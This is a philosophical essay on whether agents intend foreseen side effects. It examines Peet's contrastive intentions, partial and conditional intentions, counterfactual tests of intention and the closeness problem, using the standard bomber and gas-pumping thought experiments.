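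### What each way out costs

Harman and Goetz can say that Ben neither decided to kill the family nor intended to, which suits people who think he decided only to finish the job. But on their view, a man can be fully decided on an action while only predicting the worst thing about it. Bratman and Rozeboom avoid this and can still say that Ben chose the deaths along with the money. They have to give up the natural idea that people intend whatever they decide to do, and Rozeboom also has to say that two states share the role of concluding deliberation. Those who accept the argument keep both premises, but they must say that the tactical bomber intends the children's deaths even though he would be relieved to find the school empty. Peet tries to keep versions of both premises without this result, by holding that Ben intends to kill the family *rather than stop pumping* but does not intend it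 outright.

Giving up the link between deciding and intending seems like the smallest of these losses. The link seems obvious because people usually have to act on what they decide. Someone who decides to paint a room, for example, has to buy the paint. But when someone decides on an action despite a side effect, she usually doesn't have to do anything more to bring the effect about. Ordinary speakers are most inclined in these cases to say that she decided on the effect without intending it.

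## Intending an outcome without full commitment to it

The arguments over Ben's decision all assume that intending always connects an agent with a single thing. Peet rejects this and proposes that at least some intentions connect an agent, an action and an alternative to that action. On this view, which he calls *contrastivism*, Ben intends to kill the family *rather than stop pumping*, but he does not intend to kill them *rather than let them live*.

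Ben has settled on killing the family rather than stopping, but he has not settled on killing them over every way they might survive. Stopping is the only way he can let them live, so stopping and their survival can look like the same alternative. But they would also live if they walked out while he went on filling the house with gas, and he would be glad if they did.

Preferences have the same structure. Someone who prefers tea to coffee may still prefer water to tea. Peet also borrows a comparison from the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer. A person looking at a photograph may know that it shows George Bush and not Janet Jackson, but not whether it shows Bush or Will Ferrell, a comedian known for impersonating Bush. She has partly answered the question of whether the man is Bush. Peet thinks that Ben has similarly given a partial answer to the question of whether to kill the family.

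### Two readings that Peet rejects

"Rather than" sometimes just means "and not". Someone who intends to eat the salad rather than the chips usually intends to eat the salad and not to eat the chips. If the sentence about Ben worked this way, it would mean that he intends to kill the family and not to stop pumping. He would then intend to kill the family, which Peet denies. In the longer version of his paper, Peet gives an example that doesn't fit this reading. A police officer who wants to quit rather than be held accountable may not want to quit at all, since she would presumably prefer to keep her job and escape accountability.

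A trivial form of contrastivism, which Peet calls boring, holds that whoever intends to do something intends to do it rather than not do it. This doesn't help with Ben, because it still gives him an *all-out commitment* to the killing, a commitment to that outcome as such. People with an all-out commitment can change their minds, but they cannot knowingly act against it without giving up the intention. But if the family left and Ben carried on pumping, he would not be giving up anything he had intended. Peet therefore needs a *robust* contrastivism, on which a person can intend one thing rather than a second without intending it rather than a third.

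A more familiar state, *conditional intention*, might explain Ben's case equally well. This is an intention to do something if a certain condition holds, and Ben might intend to kill the family if his only other option is to stop pumping. Peet argues that a conditional intention can differ from an intention to do one thing rather than another. Suppose a diner orders soup because she believes that only soup and fish are left, when there is also stew. She has carried out her intention to have soup rather than fish. But an intention to have soup *if* soup and fish were the only options would not have applied, because its condition was not met.

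The condition could instead concern what the diner believes her options are. Peet objects that a conditional intention leads to action by producing an all-out intention once the agent believes the condition holds, and Ben never forms an all-out intention to kill. This account of conditional intentions is disputed. In a reply to Kirk Ludwig, Luca Ferrero argues that the original intention continues when its condition is settled, whereas on Ludwig's account a distinct, unconditional intention seems to arise. If Ferrero is right, Peet's objection is weaker than it looks. Peet doesn't need to win this argument, though, and he admits that reducing contrastive intentions to conditional ones would make them easier to understand.

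### Weaker versions of the premises

The argument from whole-package choice has two premises, that Ben decided on the deaths and that rational people intend what they decide on. Peet keeps both by distinguishing two kinds of decision. If someone asked Ben whether he had decided to kill the family or to stop pumping, he would have to answer that he had decided to kill them. But he is settled on killing them only because it comes with the pumping, and only as long as he is settled on pumping. He has made a qualified decision, to kill them rather than stop.

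The first premise then becomes the claim that a person who goes ahead after seriously considering an effect makes *at least* a qualified decision to bring it about. The second becomes that a rational person who makes a qualified decision forms an intention with the same qualification. Together they imply only that Ben intends to kill the family rather than stop pumping. Peet suggests that "Ben intended to kill the family" sounds false because people hear a claim about all-out intention when no alternative is mentioned.

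Peet treats the Simple View in the same way. In his version, a person who does something intentionally must intend to do it rather than at least one alternative. Ben meets this condition, so he can kill the family intentionally without an all-out intention to kill them.

The revised premise about decisions retains most of the original's appeal. Bratman objected that Ben would be in bad faith if he claimed to have decided only to pump gas, but Ben makes no such claim if he admits that he chose the deaths over stopping. The revised Simple View loses more of its appeal. The original was attractive because intentional action seemed to require aiming at what one does, and Ben satisfies the revised version without aiming at the deaths.

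Peet also applies contrastivism to Bratman's two video games, in which a player tries to hit both targets knowing he can hit only one. The player intends to hit the first target rather than neither, and the second rather than neither. These intentions are consistent because he doesn't intend to hit either target rather than the other.

Peet argues that these intentions do not add up to an irrational intention to hit both, although intentions of this form sometimes do seem to combine. Someone who intends to go to the gym rather than the party, and to the library rather than the party, seems to intend to go to both the gym and the library. These serve separate ends, so going to one gives no reason to skip the other. Peet contrasts this with a man who goes out in a good suit when rain and wind are possible. He takes an umbrella, and an ugly coat in case the wind makes the umbrella useless. He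 intends to use the umbrella rather than get wet, and to wear the coat rather than get wet, but he does not intend to use both, since he won't need the coat if the umbrella works.

The same reasoning applies to Millie, who posts a bomb to kill either Mr or Ms Smith. She intends to kill Mr Smith rather than kill neither of them, and has the same intention about Ms Smith. When Mr Smith opens the parcel, her intention about Ms Smith lapses without being frustrated.

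### What Ben still has to work out

The main argument that Ben doesn't intend the deaths relied on Bratman's three roles of intention. Peet replies that only all-out intentions need to play all three. A merely contrastive intention still filters options, but less strictly. Ben must reject any option that would save the family by ending the pumping, but he can still take one that would save them and let him keep pumping.

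Ben doesn't have to look for a way to kill the family either, but Peet thinks he faces a different practical problem. Pumping gas is easy, whereas killing innocent people is hard for almost anyone. Ben will probably lose his nerve unless he finds some way to keep going, such as looking away, blocking out the screams or picturing his life with the money. Peet takes this to show that Ben is committed to the killing and cannot just wait for it to happen. He proposes that intentions are preference-like commitments that guide action and pose practical problems, which include how to keep going as well as how to find a means. All-out intentions are those that hold against every alternative.

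Ben's belief that the family will die might be enough to explain why he has to steel himself. To rule this out, Peet changes the case so that Ben expects the family to smell the gas and escape, but resolves to keep pumping in the unlikely event that they stay. Ben faces the same struggle without believing that anyone will die. This is a good reply to an explanation that relies on that belief alone. But Ben also intends to keep pumping *whatever the family does*. This intention is about the pumping, and it explains why he has to steel himself just as well as an intention to kill would.

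Peet also suggests, partly on linguistic evidence, that all intentions may be contrastive. "The colours and the feathers are light" sounds odd because "light" has to mean two things at once. But Ben could say in one sentence that he intends to settle his debts and to kill the family rather than stop pumping, and this wouldn't sound odd in that way. So "intend" presumably has one meaning throughout, with an unspoken alternative in the part about debts. The test seems unreliable here, because "I'll ring my mother and walk home rather than take the bus" is just as natural, and nobody would conclude that ringing one's mother involves a hidden alternative. Peet's treatment of Ben requires only that some intentions are contrastive, not all.

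### Other ways to stop short

The philosopher Richard Holton, in *Bibliography*, an annotated list of his work, describes a *partial intention* as related to an ordinary intention much as partial belief is related to full belief. Archer, in *Do We Need Partial Intentions?*, discusses Holton's example of someone whose library books are badly overdue. He could drop them off on the way home, but he knows he may forget, so he packs both the books and the laptop he would need to renew them online. For Holton, his intention to return the books is partial because he also has another intention meant to achieve the same end.

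This person has not settled on one plan. Holton allows him to have two partial intentions that cannot both succeed, although two ordinary intentions of that kind would be irrational. Archer objects that Holton only describes when people have partial intentions and doesn't explain what a partial intention is. Archer suggests that the borrower fully intends to *try* each plan. Holton's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also thinks that full intentions can account for the cases in his book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, if the intentions' contents are described correctly.

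Whoever is right, Holton's definition does not apply to the deaths in Ben's case. A partial intention is designed to achieve an end. Killing the family is not a plan for earning the fee, so it cannot be one of two competing plans for doing so.

Simon Goldstein's *A Preface Paradox for Intention* offers a broader theory, on which people intend something to the degree that they have the dispositions typical of full intention. On this theory, Ben would intend the family's deaths to a very low degree, if at all, because he would not look for ways to kill them or stop them leaving. But a single degree leaves out the distinction Peet wants to capture, since Ben may be completely committed to killing the family rather than stopping, but not at all committed to killing them rather than seeing them escape.

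Uncertainty can also make an intention seem incomplete. Lennertz (2023), in *Uncertainty and Intention*, imagines a woman telling her roommate on a busy Friday, "I will probably go to the store today." She seems to have some kind of intention already, since the roommate could fairly complain if she then lent out the car she needed for the trip. Lennertz finds two explanations plausible. She may have an ordinary intention to go without believing that she will, or she may have a partial intention that doesn't commit her to going. He doesn't choose between them, but he doubts that commitment, in its ordinary sense, comes in degrees. A person who gives up chocolate for Lent except on Fridays has a different commitment from someone who gives it up altogether, not a weaker one.

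Unlike this speaker, who aims to reach the store without being sure that she will, Ben is sure that the family will die but isn't aiming at their deaths. A theory of how people can intend outcomes they don't fully expect doesn't establish whether they intend the outcomes they do expect.

Someone with a conditional intention may never have occasion to act on it. According to Lennertz, Ludwig thinks of conditional intentions as states that guide planning for contingencies. For example, someone might intend to go to the store if it is open until nine. She can be as firm about this as about any other plan, but if the store closes early, she has neither carried out her intention nor failed to. The condition can also include a side effect, as when Ben intends to keep pumping even if the family stays inside, but he still intends only to pump if that happens.

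*Pro-Tempore Disjunctive Intentions* (Ferrero 2016) discusses people who intend to do one of two things but haven't decided which. A traveller is settled on going to either a conference in Italy or a simultaneous festival in Austria, but does not yet know which would be better. He pursues both for now, and will drop one when he learns more or can no longer keep both open. He isn't indifferent between them, as he might be between two cookies on a tray. Ferrero regards this as a full intention with a complex content, and argues that it makes Holton's partial intentions unnecessary. He also argues that partial intentions explain too little. Someone deciding how to clear a fallen tree may phone a tree company now because he will be busy later preparing to saw the tree himself. A partial intention to use the company doesn't explain the timing of the call, which depends on his plan to prepare the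 saw.

Ferrero's account fits Millie, who fully intends to kill one or other of the Smiths. It doesn't fit Ben, because killing the family is not an option he is keeping open in order to reach his goal. So the cases of Millie and the video games give contrastivism only modest support, because other theories can handle them too. Contrastivism offers something distinctive in its treatment of side effects.

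A closer rival theory makes intention depend on the question a person is deciding instead of on an alternative. In *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention*, Beddor and Goldstein hold that a person intends an outcome only if it occurs in every possible situation that fits her intentions and is part of an answer to the practical question she is deciding. Suppose Carol plans to get drunk and knows that she will have a hangover. She is deciding whether to buy alcohol and drink it. The hangover meets the first condition, but it is not part of an answer to her question, so on this theory she does not intend it.

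A more thoughtful Carol, who weighs the hangover before deciding, raises the same problem for Beddor and Goldstein as Ben does, because the hangover now seems to be part of what she is deciding about. They suggest leaving out of her practical question anything she doesn't believe will help satisfy her desires overall. On this view, she does not intend the hangover, as we would ordinarily say, and Ben would not intend the deaths. But this relies on a distinction between what serves a person's desires and what merely accompanies it, which the theory of questions does not itself provide. Peet, unlike Beddor and Goldstein, can also say that Carol intended to have a hangover rather than stay sober.

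### Is this only preference?

Ben prefers a future with both the money and the deaths to one with neither. A sceptic may think Peet has merely renamed this preference.

Peet insists that the comparison with preference concerns only structure. People can have a preference without being settled on anything, as Ben might while still making up his mind. They can also settle on something without preferring it, as when a traveller who thinks two trains are equally good decides on the nine o'clock. She then intends to take it rather than the ten o'clock. This answers the objection as it stands.

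The objection becomes harder to answer if the sceptic points to Ben's other mental states. Ben has an all-out intention to pump gas, he believes that this will kill the family, and he has accepted their deaths for the sake of his goal. These states explain why he keeps going, why he has to steel himself, and why he would let the family leave. It is hard to find anything he does that can be explained only by adding an intention to kill them. Peet says that anyone who dislikes calling the contrastive state an "intention" may treat it as a newly identified kind of mental state, and that little of substance depends on the label. But then the Simple View is strictly false, as he admits, and he has not shown that the new state is more than a combination of familiar ones.

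### Does it make intention too cheap?

If Ben intends to kill the family rather than stop pumping, people also seem to intend many harmless side effects in this way. Bratman's marathon runner, once he notices the damage to his sneakers, would intend to wear them down rather than drop out. A patient who thinks about the pain of an injection would intend to feel it rather than miss her vaccination.

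Peet can partly accept this, because these people have no all-out intention to ruin shoes or feel pain. He can also exclude effects that the agent never seriously considered. In the longer version, Peet draws on Harman's idea that some effects "raise alarm bells" and so become part of a person's reasoning. Effects that violate a norm are more likely to do this than neutral ones. Peet suggests this may explain why people are more willing to call a harmful side effect intentional than a harmless one.

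The restriction has the unwelcome result that Ben would intend the deaths if he had a conscience but not if he lacked one. Suppose killing means nothing to him. It then poses no problem for his reasoning, and Peet accepts that this Ben wouldn't even intend to kill the family rather than stop. By the revised Simple View, he wouldn't kill them intentionally either.

Peet doubts that anyone could be so indifferent, since even psychopaths face risks from killing innocent people. But those risks are sometimes negligible. We can easily imagine a commander who feels nothing for his victims and knows that no court will ever try him. Peet could avoid this result by dropping the requirement that the effect pose a problem, and counting as intended every known effect of an action that someone chooses over an alternative. But then the runner intends to wear down his sneakers after all, and everyone who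 knowingly accepts a trivial downside intends it.

### The two bombers again

The most serious worry about contrastivism is that it implies that the terror bomber and the tactical bomber have the same intention. Each goes ahead knowing that the raid will kill the children, so each intends to kill them rather than call off the raid. Their intentions differ only when the alternative is that the raid takes place and the children survive.

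| Does he intend to kill the children rather than… | Terror bomber | Tactical bomber |
|---|---|---|
| call off the raid? | Yes | Yes |
| switch to a different plan that would serve his goal without killing anyone? | Yes, unless he changes his plan | Yes, unless he changes his plan |
| bomb the same target at night, when the school is empty? | Yes | No |
| bomb the same target after the children have moved away? | Yes | No |

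To adopt the bloodless plan in the second row, each pilot would have to give up his present intention to carry out the raid, even though he might be delighted to hear of the plan. In the last two rows, the night raid and the evacuation, only the tactical bomber can keep his plan.

Peet can thus state the difference between the bombers, but it is less clear that his definition of all-out intention captures that difference. He knows that nobody compares an action with every conceivable alternative. Ferrero (2009) remarks in *Conditional Intentions* that people who say they will do something rarely mean "no matter what". Peet therefore suggests that an all-out intention might rank an action above all the *relevant* alternatives, or above everything the agent groups together as not doing it.

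Now suppose the tactical bomber must either bomb the plant and kill the children or stay at home and let them live. He prefers the first option, so killing the children ranks above every relevant alternative. By this definition, he has an all-out intention to kill them, just as the terror bomber does.

To avoid that verdict, Peet would have to count destroying the plant without killing anyone as a relevant alternative even when it is impossible. But then breaking the enemy's morale without killing anyone should presumably count too, and Bennett's regretful terror bomber ranks that above killing children, so neither bomber would have an all-out intention to kill. Unless something determines which alternatives to include, the rankings give the wrong result for one of the two bombers.

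Peet's description of all-out commitment works better than his ranking. The tactical bomber could spare the children, if circumstances allowed, and keep all his intentions, while the terror bomber would have to give one up. But to apply this test, we must already know whether the deaths are part of the bomber's plan. Contrastivism lets us state the difference between a means and a side effect more exactly, but it does not explain what makes something one rather than the other.

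### Rather than what?

Even someone who doubts that contrastive intentions are a distinct mental state can learn from asking what alternative an intended outcome is being compared with. Two people who disagree about whether Ben intended to kill the family may have different alternatives in mind. One may be thinking that he could have stopped, and the other that he would have let them go.

Defenders of double effect have to choose between these comparisons. If the principle made it especially wrong to intend a harm rather than abandon the plan, it would condemn both bombers, since the tactical bomber also refuses to call off the raid. To distinguish them, the principle has to concern harms that an agent intends in preference to carrying out the same attack without them.

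The other comparison still matters morally, because it shows what the agent was unwilling to give up. Ben killed a family rather than lose three million dollars. Someone else might flood a farmhouse, knowing a family is inside, rather than let a dam burst and drown a town. Neither wants anyone to die, but the second person is protecting other lives rather than money.

The comparisons also require different evidence. Ben's decision to keep pumping shows that he would kill the family rather than stop, but a man who hated them would have made the same decision. To tell the two men apart, we have to know what each would do if the family tried to leave and he could still fill the house with gas.

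## Tests of intention that ask what the agent would have done

Suppose the family gets up to leave while Ben is pumping. Whether he would let them go or bar the door is a fact about his *counterfactual dispositions*, meaning what he would do if circumstances differed in a specified way. Philosophers have based several tests of intention on such facts. The tests give the same answers about Ben and the two bombers, but different answers in less clear-cut cases.

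### Signs of an intention, or part of one?

A disposition might be evidence of an intention. If Ben would bar the door, he probably wants the family dead, just as someone who coughs probably has a cold. But a cough is only a symptom of a cold, and on this view Ben could likewise have either the disposition or the intention without the other.

Alternatively, to intend something might just be to have certain dispositions. One argument for this starts from functionalism, the theory that what kind of mental state something is depends on the role it plays. If the three roles that Bratman describes make a state an intention, then someone intends an outcome whenever she is disposed to treat it in those three ways. A man might have all these dispositions towards meeting his friends for a beer on Friday. He emails them, and he puts off reminding one friend about a debt in case the reminder keeps that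 friend away. If an intention is nothing more than these dispositions, he intends that they all meet, even though he can't control whether they come. Many philosophers think, by contrast, that people can intend only what is up to them.

A test that requires all three dispositions may be too strict. Liao (2008), in *The Loop Case and Kamm’s Doctrine of Triple Effect*, imagines a man at a party whose mortal enemy asks him to pass a tray. The man happens to notice that the tray contains nuts, to which his enemy has a deadly allergy. His enemy does not realise the danger, and the man passes the tray. He did not search for a way to kill anyone, and if his enemy decided not to eat, he would not try another way. Liao thinks the man still clearly intends to kill his enemy.

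Whether he intends the death seems to depend on why he passes the tray. If he would pass it to anyone who asked, and is merely glad of what will happen, the death could be a welcome side effect. If he passes it *because* it will kill his enemy, he intends the death, and Liao is right that someone can have an intention without being disposed to persist. But even then, his action must depend somehow on his belief that the nuts will kill, and the tests are meant to specify how.

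### Acting without the effect

The simplest test, the *absence test*, asks whether the agent would still have acted if he had believed that the effect would not occur. If not, he intended it. Bennett noticed that this question is ambiguous, because a bomber who came to believe that no civilians would die might change many of his other beliefs too. Bennett considers three readings:

1. Only the belief about the deaths changes. The terror bomber still believes that his raid will break the enemy's morale, so he flies, and so does the tactical bomber. By this reading, neither intends the deaths.
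2. The bomber also changes every belief that he would infer was false. The terror bomber infers that morale will hold and stays at home. But the tactical bomber thinks that he can't destroy the factory without killing civilians, so he infers that the factory will survive, and he stays at home too. By this reading, both intend the deaths.
3. The bomber changes only his beliefs about what the deaths would have caused. The terror bomber stays at home. The tactical bomber flies, because the deaths do not cause the factory's destruction.

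Only the third reading separates the two bombers. It also gives the expected answer about Ben, who would still pump because he would earn his fee even if the family survived.

The test has trouble with people who have more than one sufficient reason to act. Duff describes someone who returns a lost wallet to get a reward, but who would have returned it anyway because it belongs to someone else. A more sinister example is a bomber who wants to destroy a factory and also to kill the children in the school next door, and thinks either aim is worth the flight. He would still fly if the school were empty, so by the absence test he does not intend to kill the children.

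Duff responds that such cases describe the person's aim incompletely. The man with the wallet wants to get the reward *or* return lost property, and he would not act if he thought he would do neither. This is a reasonable repair, but it means that whoever applies the test must already know both aims.

### Success and failure

Duff's own *failure test* avoids this difficulty by relying on how the agent would regard the result. He intended an expected effect if he would have considered the action a failure without it. The bomber with two aims would think his raid had partly failed if the school turned out to be empty, even if he had destroyed the factory.

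Duff applies the test to Barrett, who set off a bomb beside a prison to free his Fenian (Irish republican) friends inside. The blast killed twelve local residents. A court convicted him of murder, reasoning that he must have realised the bomb would probably kill someone. Duff argues that Barrett intended to blow a hole in the wall but not to kill anyone, because his plan would have succeeded just as well if nobody had died. This would be true even if Barrett had been certain that people would die. Duff still holds him fully responsible for the deaths.

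An apparent problem is that an action can succeed even when the agent's means fail. Duff considers a man who sends a woman a fraudulent begging letter. She sees through it but sends him money anyway. His action succeeded even though he failed to deceive her, yet he plainly intended to deceive her. Duff answers that we must apply the test in light of what the agent believed when he acted. When the man posted the letter, he thought he would get no money unless he deceived her.

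The same answer works for a terror bomber who learns that the enemy has surrendered even though every civilian somehow survived. He may be delighted, but when he took off he believed that his raid would fail unless it killed people.

In *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, Markoč (2016) argues instead that a bomber who really intended to kill the civilians would not be glad that they survived, and that a bomber who was glad must have intended something else, such as to bomb them whether or not they died. This seems wrong, because it would mean that nobody could intend a death as a means while regretting it. Markoč concedes that his answer depends on the controversial assumption that people are attracted to the effects they intend for more than their usefulness.

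He does make a useful point about evidence, though. If thick cloud hides the factory, a tactical bomber might treat dead civilians as the only sign that his bombs are landing in the right place, and keep bombing until he sees some. If he heard that everyone had survived, he would think he had failed, but only because he would infer that he had missed. So when we ask whether the bomber would regard the raid as a failure, we should suppose that he knows what happened to the factory but still has the view he held at the time of how the raid was supposed to work.

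### Another way of carrying out the plan

A third test, the *avoidance test*, builds on Peet's observation that Ben would let the family live if he could keep pumping. By this test, an agent does not intend an effect if he would take an equally good way of carrying out the same plan without it. The tactical bomber, for example, would choose a night raid if it were just as likely to destroy the factory.

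The test needs the words "the same plan" because Bennett's regretful terror bomber would also prefer a bloodless way to lower morale. If the test covered any route to victory, it would imply that he does not intend the deaths either. It must cover only other ways of carrying out his plan, which is to break morale *by killing civilians*, and none of those would spare them.

To avoid circularity, we can identify the bomber's plan from how he thinks his action will bring about his end, without first deciding what he intends. The terror bomber expects his bombs to cause deaths, the deaths to cause despair, and despair to cause surrender. The tactical bomber expects his bombs to wreck a factory and the loss of the factory to weaken the enemy's army. If we remove the deaths, the terror bomber no longer has a way to bring about surrender, but the tactical bomber can still weaken the army by wrecking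 the factory.

Under the definition in *Intentions, motives and the doctrine of double effect*, a person intends an effect if and only if it is his end or he believes it is part of the causal sequence that will lead to his end. Asking what he would do in other circumstances is then a way to find out what sequence he has in mind.

### If the effect were going to happen anyway

In the *guarantee test*, which reverses the absence test, the effect is certain to occur whatever the agent does. If he would then have no reason to act, he intended the effect. If an epidemic were about to kill the enemy's civilians and cause the same despair, the terror bomber would have no reason to fly. The tactical bomber would still have a reason to fly, because he wants to destroy a factory, and Ben would still have his fee to earn.

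*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a precise version of this test by defining intention for artificial agents mathematically. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) starts from a similar intuition, that an agent intends an outcome if the agent would not have taken the action had it been unable to affect that outcome.

As with the absence test, the result depends on what else changes. If another squadron were about to bomb the whole district, the civilians would certainly die, but the factory would burn too, so the tactical bomber could stay at home. We therefore have to imagine that the deaths and their consequences are guaranteed, but that nothing else the raid would have achieved is.

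The four tests agree about the three main cases:

| Test | Ben | Terror bomber | Tactical bomber |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Absence:** would he still act if he believed nobody would die? | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Failure:** would he regard the action as a failure if nobody died? | No | Yes | No |
| **Avoidance:** would he take an equally good way of carrying out the same plan without the deaths? | Yes | No, because there is none | Yes |
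| **Guarantee:** would he lose his reason to act if the deaths were certain anyway? | No | Yes | No |
| **Does he intend the deaths?** | No | Yes | No |

### Kamm's party

Liao and Markoč both discuss a well-known counterexample to the absence test from the philosopher Frances Kamm. Someone wants to give a party to have fun. She knows that it will leave a big mess, but she expects her friends to feel indebted to her and help clean up, so she goes ahead. She would not have given the party if she had believed that they would not help. Yet she isn't giving it *in order to* make them feel indebted or to get her house cleaned. Kamm concludes that a person can act because an effect will occur without intending it.

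The guarantee test gives the right answer here. If the host's friends were going to clean her house that weekend whether or not she gave a party, she would still want to give one. If fun were guaranteed without a party, she would have no reason to give one. So she intends the fun and not the help. Their help only removes a reason against the party, and such an effect can be necessary for her decision without being one of her aims.

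The failure test is less clear. If everyone had a wonderful time and then went home without washing a glass, the host might say that the party was a success but that she wished she hadn't given it, or she might call the whole evening a failure. The test works only if "failure" means that she didn't achieve her aim, rather than that the party wasn't worth the trouble. We can't tell which she means unless we already have some idea of her aim.

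Liao accepts Kamm's account of the party but disagrees when she applies it to a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track. The side track loops back towards the five, but a man is sitting on it, and his body will stop the trolley. Kamm argues that a person could divert the trolley because it will hit the man, but not in order to hit him. The person's aim would be to stop it from hitting the five from the front, and the collision would only remove the new threat that it will loop back and hit them from behind. Liao replies that nobody has such a peculiar aim, since a trolley kills people just as surely from behind. He says the aim is to stop it from hitting the five at all, and hitting the man is the means. He seems to be right, and his reply shows how easily someone can turn a means into a mere condition by describing the end more narrowly.

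The guarantee test can miss an intended effect when the agent has another reason to act. Suppose a terror bomber thinks the enemy will surrender only if he both kills civilians and destroys the radio station that could calm the survivors, and that a single raid will do both. If the deaths were guaranteed, he would still fly in order to destroy the station, so the test implies that he does not intend to kill anyone. One remedy is to guarantee several effects together, find the smallest group that would remove his reason to fly, and count every effect in that group as intended. Here that group is the deaths and the loss of the station. The remedy also counts both aims as intended for the bomber who wants to destroy a factory and kill children. The clean-up after Kamm's party still does not count as intended, because guaranteeing the fun would by itself remove the reason to hold the party.

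### The problem of closeness

Bennett raises a more fundamental difficulty. The terror bomber needs the enemy to believe, until the war ends, that civilians have died. For this he needs the civilians' bodies to be in a state that convinces everyone they are dead, but only until then. If they all came back to life after the surrender, his plan would still have worked. So he apparently intends them only to *seem* dead for a while, and merely foresees that they will really be dead.

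None of the four tests prevents this result. The bomber would still fly if he believed his victims would later revive, and he would not think the raid had failed. He would gladly accept a plan in which they did revive, and if he were guaranteed only that they would be dead *after* the war, he would still have to bomb them now. Under these tests, we can describe an effect as finely as we like, and almost any harm has some part that the agent could do without. By the same reasoning, an arsonist who burns down his building for the insurance intends it to be destroyed only until the company pays.

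The *closeness problem* is that some harms are so closely tied to an agent's means that it seems absurd to call them side effects, but it is hard to say why. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, quote Philippa Foot's example of cavers trapped by a fat man who is stuck in the mouth of a flooding cave. They have a stick of dynamite. It would be ridiculous for them to say that they didn't want to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces. If that excuse worked, McMahan (1994) says in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, the doctrine would become "limitlessly permissive".

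One might reply that anything very close to an intended effect is also intended, but Foot herself saw how hard it would be to say what counts as close enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no clear resolution has emerged. Gilbert Harman suggested that an agent who has never distinguished being dead from seeming dead can't intend one without the other. This would solve the problem for most real bombers, but Bennett points out that the problem returns once an agent thinks of the distinction, perhaps because a philosopher has asked him about it.

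Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tries to make the problem irrelevant by revising double effect. In his version, the test is whether the agent harms people by deliberately involving them in something because their involvement serves his purpose. The agent need not intend the harm itself. The terror bomber meets this test even if he needs his victims only to seem dead, since he has to do something to *them*. The tactical bomber needs nothing from the civilians near the factory, and Ben needs nothing from the family. Quinn thinks that harm like the terror bomber's is harder to justify because the agent presumes that the victims are available for his use.

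Fischer and colleagues object with a story about Jack, who wants to ask Mary for a date in the library but would feel awkward with Sam sitting there. So he lies to Sam about some music at a coffeehouse. Sam drives off to hear it, and a drunk driver hits his car and kills him. Jack involves Sam in something for his own purposes, and Sam dies as a result, but Jack doesn't aim at anything like a death.

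Quinn could answer that the harm must come from the feature of Sam's involvement that was useful to Jack, which was Sam's absence from the library and not his drive. But then the terror bomber could say that his victims were useful to him because they seemed dead, and that their actual deaths were incidental. So the closeness problem comes back. Quinn could also require that the agent foresee the harm, which would exclude Jack, who had no idea that Sam would crash. But this would not settle whether the terror bomber intends to kill, because Quinn's proposal replaces that question with another.

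Ferzan (2008), in *Beyond Intention*, argues that an intention covers more than the feature of a result that motivated the agent. Someone who intends "to kill Sally" intends to kill her under the many meanings that Sally has for the killer, including that Sally is a human being. In the same way, a person can't intend to decapitate someone without intending to kill him. On this view, the terror bomber intends real deaths, because he understands that wrecking people's bodies is killing them.

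Ferzan acknowledges a drawback of this answer. If intentions include more than the agent's reasons for acting, we can no longer tell from them exactly why the agent acted, and Ferzan concludes that anyone who cares about those reasons should stop relying on intentions. Her view also needs a limit on what intentions include. The tactical bomber understands his raid as one that will kill children, so unless something excludes that understanding from his intention, her view implies that he intends their deaths too.

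It may be better to concede part of Bennett's point. Even if the terror bomber does not strictly intend that his victims be dead forever, he intends to blow their bodies apart, which is a terrible thing to intend and something the tactical bomber does not intend. Bennett mentions this option and would be astonished if defenders of double effect took it, but it still distinguishes the two bombers. Ben's case doesn't raise the problem, because he has no use for the family's bodies in any condition.

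### Reluctance, indifference and pleasure

People who do not intend a harm can have very different attitudes to it. Suppose Ben learns that the family will leave the house within an hour, and that he can wait for them and still collect the whole fee. A reluctant Ben waits. An indifferent Ben has no reason either way, so he may carry on pumping because he has already started. A Ben who dislikes the family would rather not wait.

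The absence, failure and guarantee tests give the same result for all three Bens. Each would pump gas into an empty house, would count the job as a success if the family survived, and would still need to pump if they were going to die anyway. The avoidance test gives different results, because only the reluctant Ben would reliably take the harmless option. So it partly measures how the agent feels about the harm. To make it a test of intention alone, we should ask whether the agent *could* take the harmless option without giving up anything he was acting for, as all three Bens could.

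Duff gives an example of a welcome side effect. A teacher fails a student's essay, knowing that the grade will hurt her. She has annoyed him all term, and he wants her to be hurt. But if he gives the grade because the essay deserves it, and would not think his action had been unsuccessful if she shrugged it off, he does not intend to hurt her. Duff admits that such a teacher might be lying about his reason, but the teacher's claim could be true. That possibility is enough to show that someone can want and expect an effect without intending it.

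How much an agent would give up to avoid a harm is a good measure of his reluctance to cause it. We know that Ben would not give up three million dollars to save the family, but he might give up half the fee, a thousand dollars, or nothing. Someone who says he deeply regrets a harm but would not accept the slightest inconvenience to prevent it is hardly reluctant. The Stanford entry suggests that agents who regret causing harm will be disposed to avoid or reduce it. It also endorses Michael Walzer's argument that those who cause harm as a side effect must accept some extra risk, or forgo some benefit, to keep the harm small. A tactical bomber who intends no deaths still violates this requirement if he never asks whether he could fly at night.

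Bennett suggests that killing people as a side effect is in one way worse than using them. In a passage that E-International Relations quotes, he says that such a killer treats his victims "as nothing", since they play no part in his plan. This describes the indifferent bomber fairly but is less fair to the reluctant one, who may have spent a week looking for a safer route. His victims affected his plan even though he had no use for them.

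### Dispositions that nothing triggers

The tactical bomber who hates the children would have delayed his raid until the school was full, if given the choice. Another pilot with the same orders would have done almost anything to spare them. It is not obvious whether the two intended different things or whether the first is just a much worse person.

If intentions consist in dispositions, the hateful pilot's readiness to delay seems to count towards an intention to kill. We can't dismiss that readiness just because nothing triggered it. A terror bomber whose raid went to plan never had to make a second attempt, but he was ready to, and that readiness was part of his intention to kill.

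The two dispositions have different sources, though. The terror bomber would return because he is already carrying out a plan that requires the deaths. The hateful pilot would delay because the offer would give him a chance to act on his hatred, and he would then form a new plan. A person can be disposed to form an intention without yet having it. Someone who would steal a bicycle if she found it unlocked does not intend to steal it as she walks past it locked. So the hateful pilot probably does not intend the deaths, unless he flew partly in the hope of killing children.

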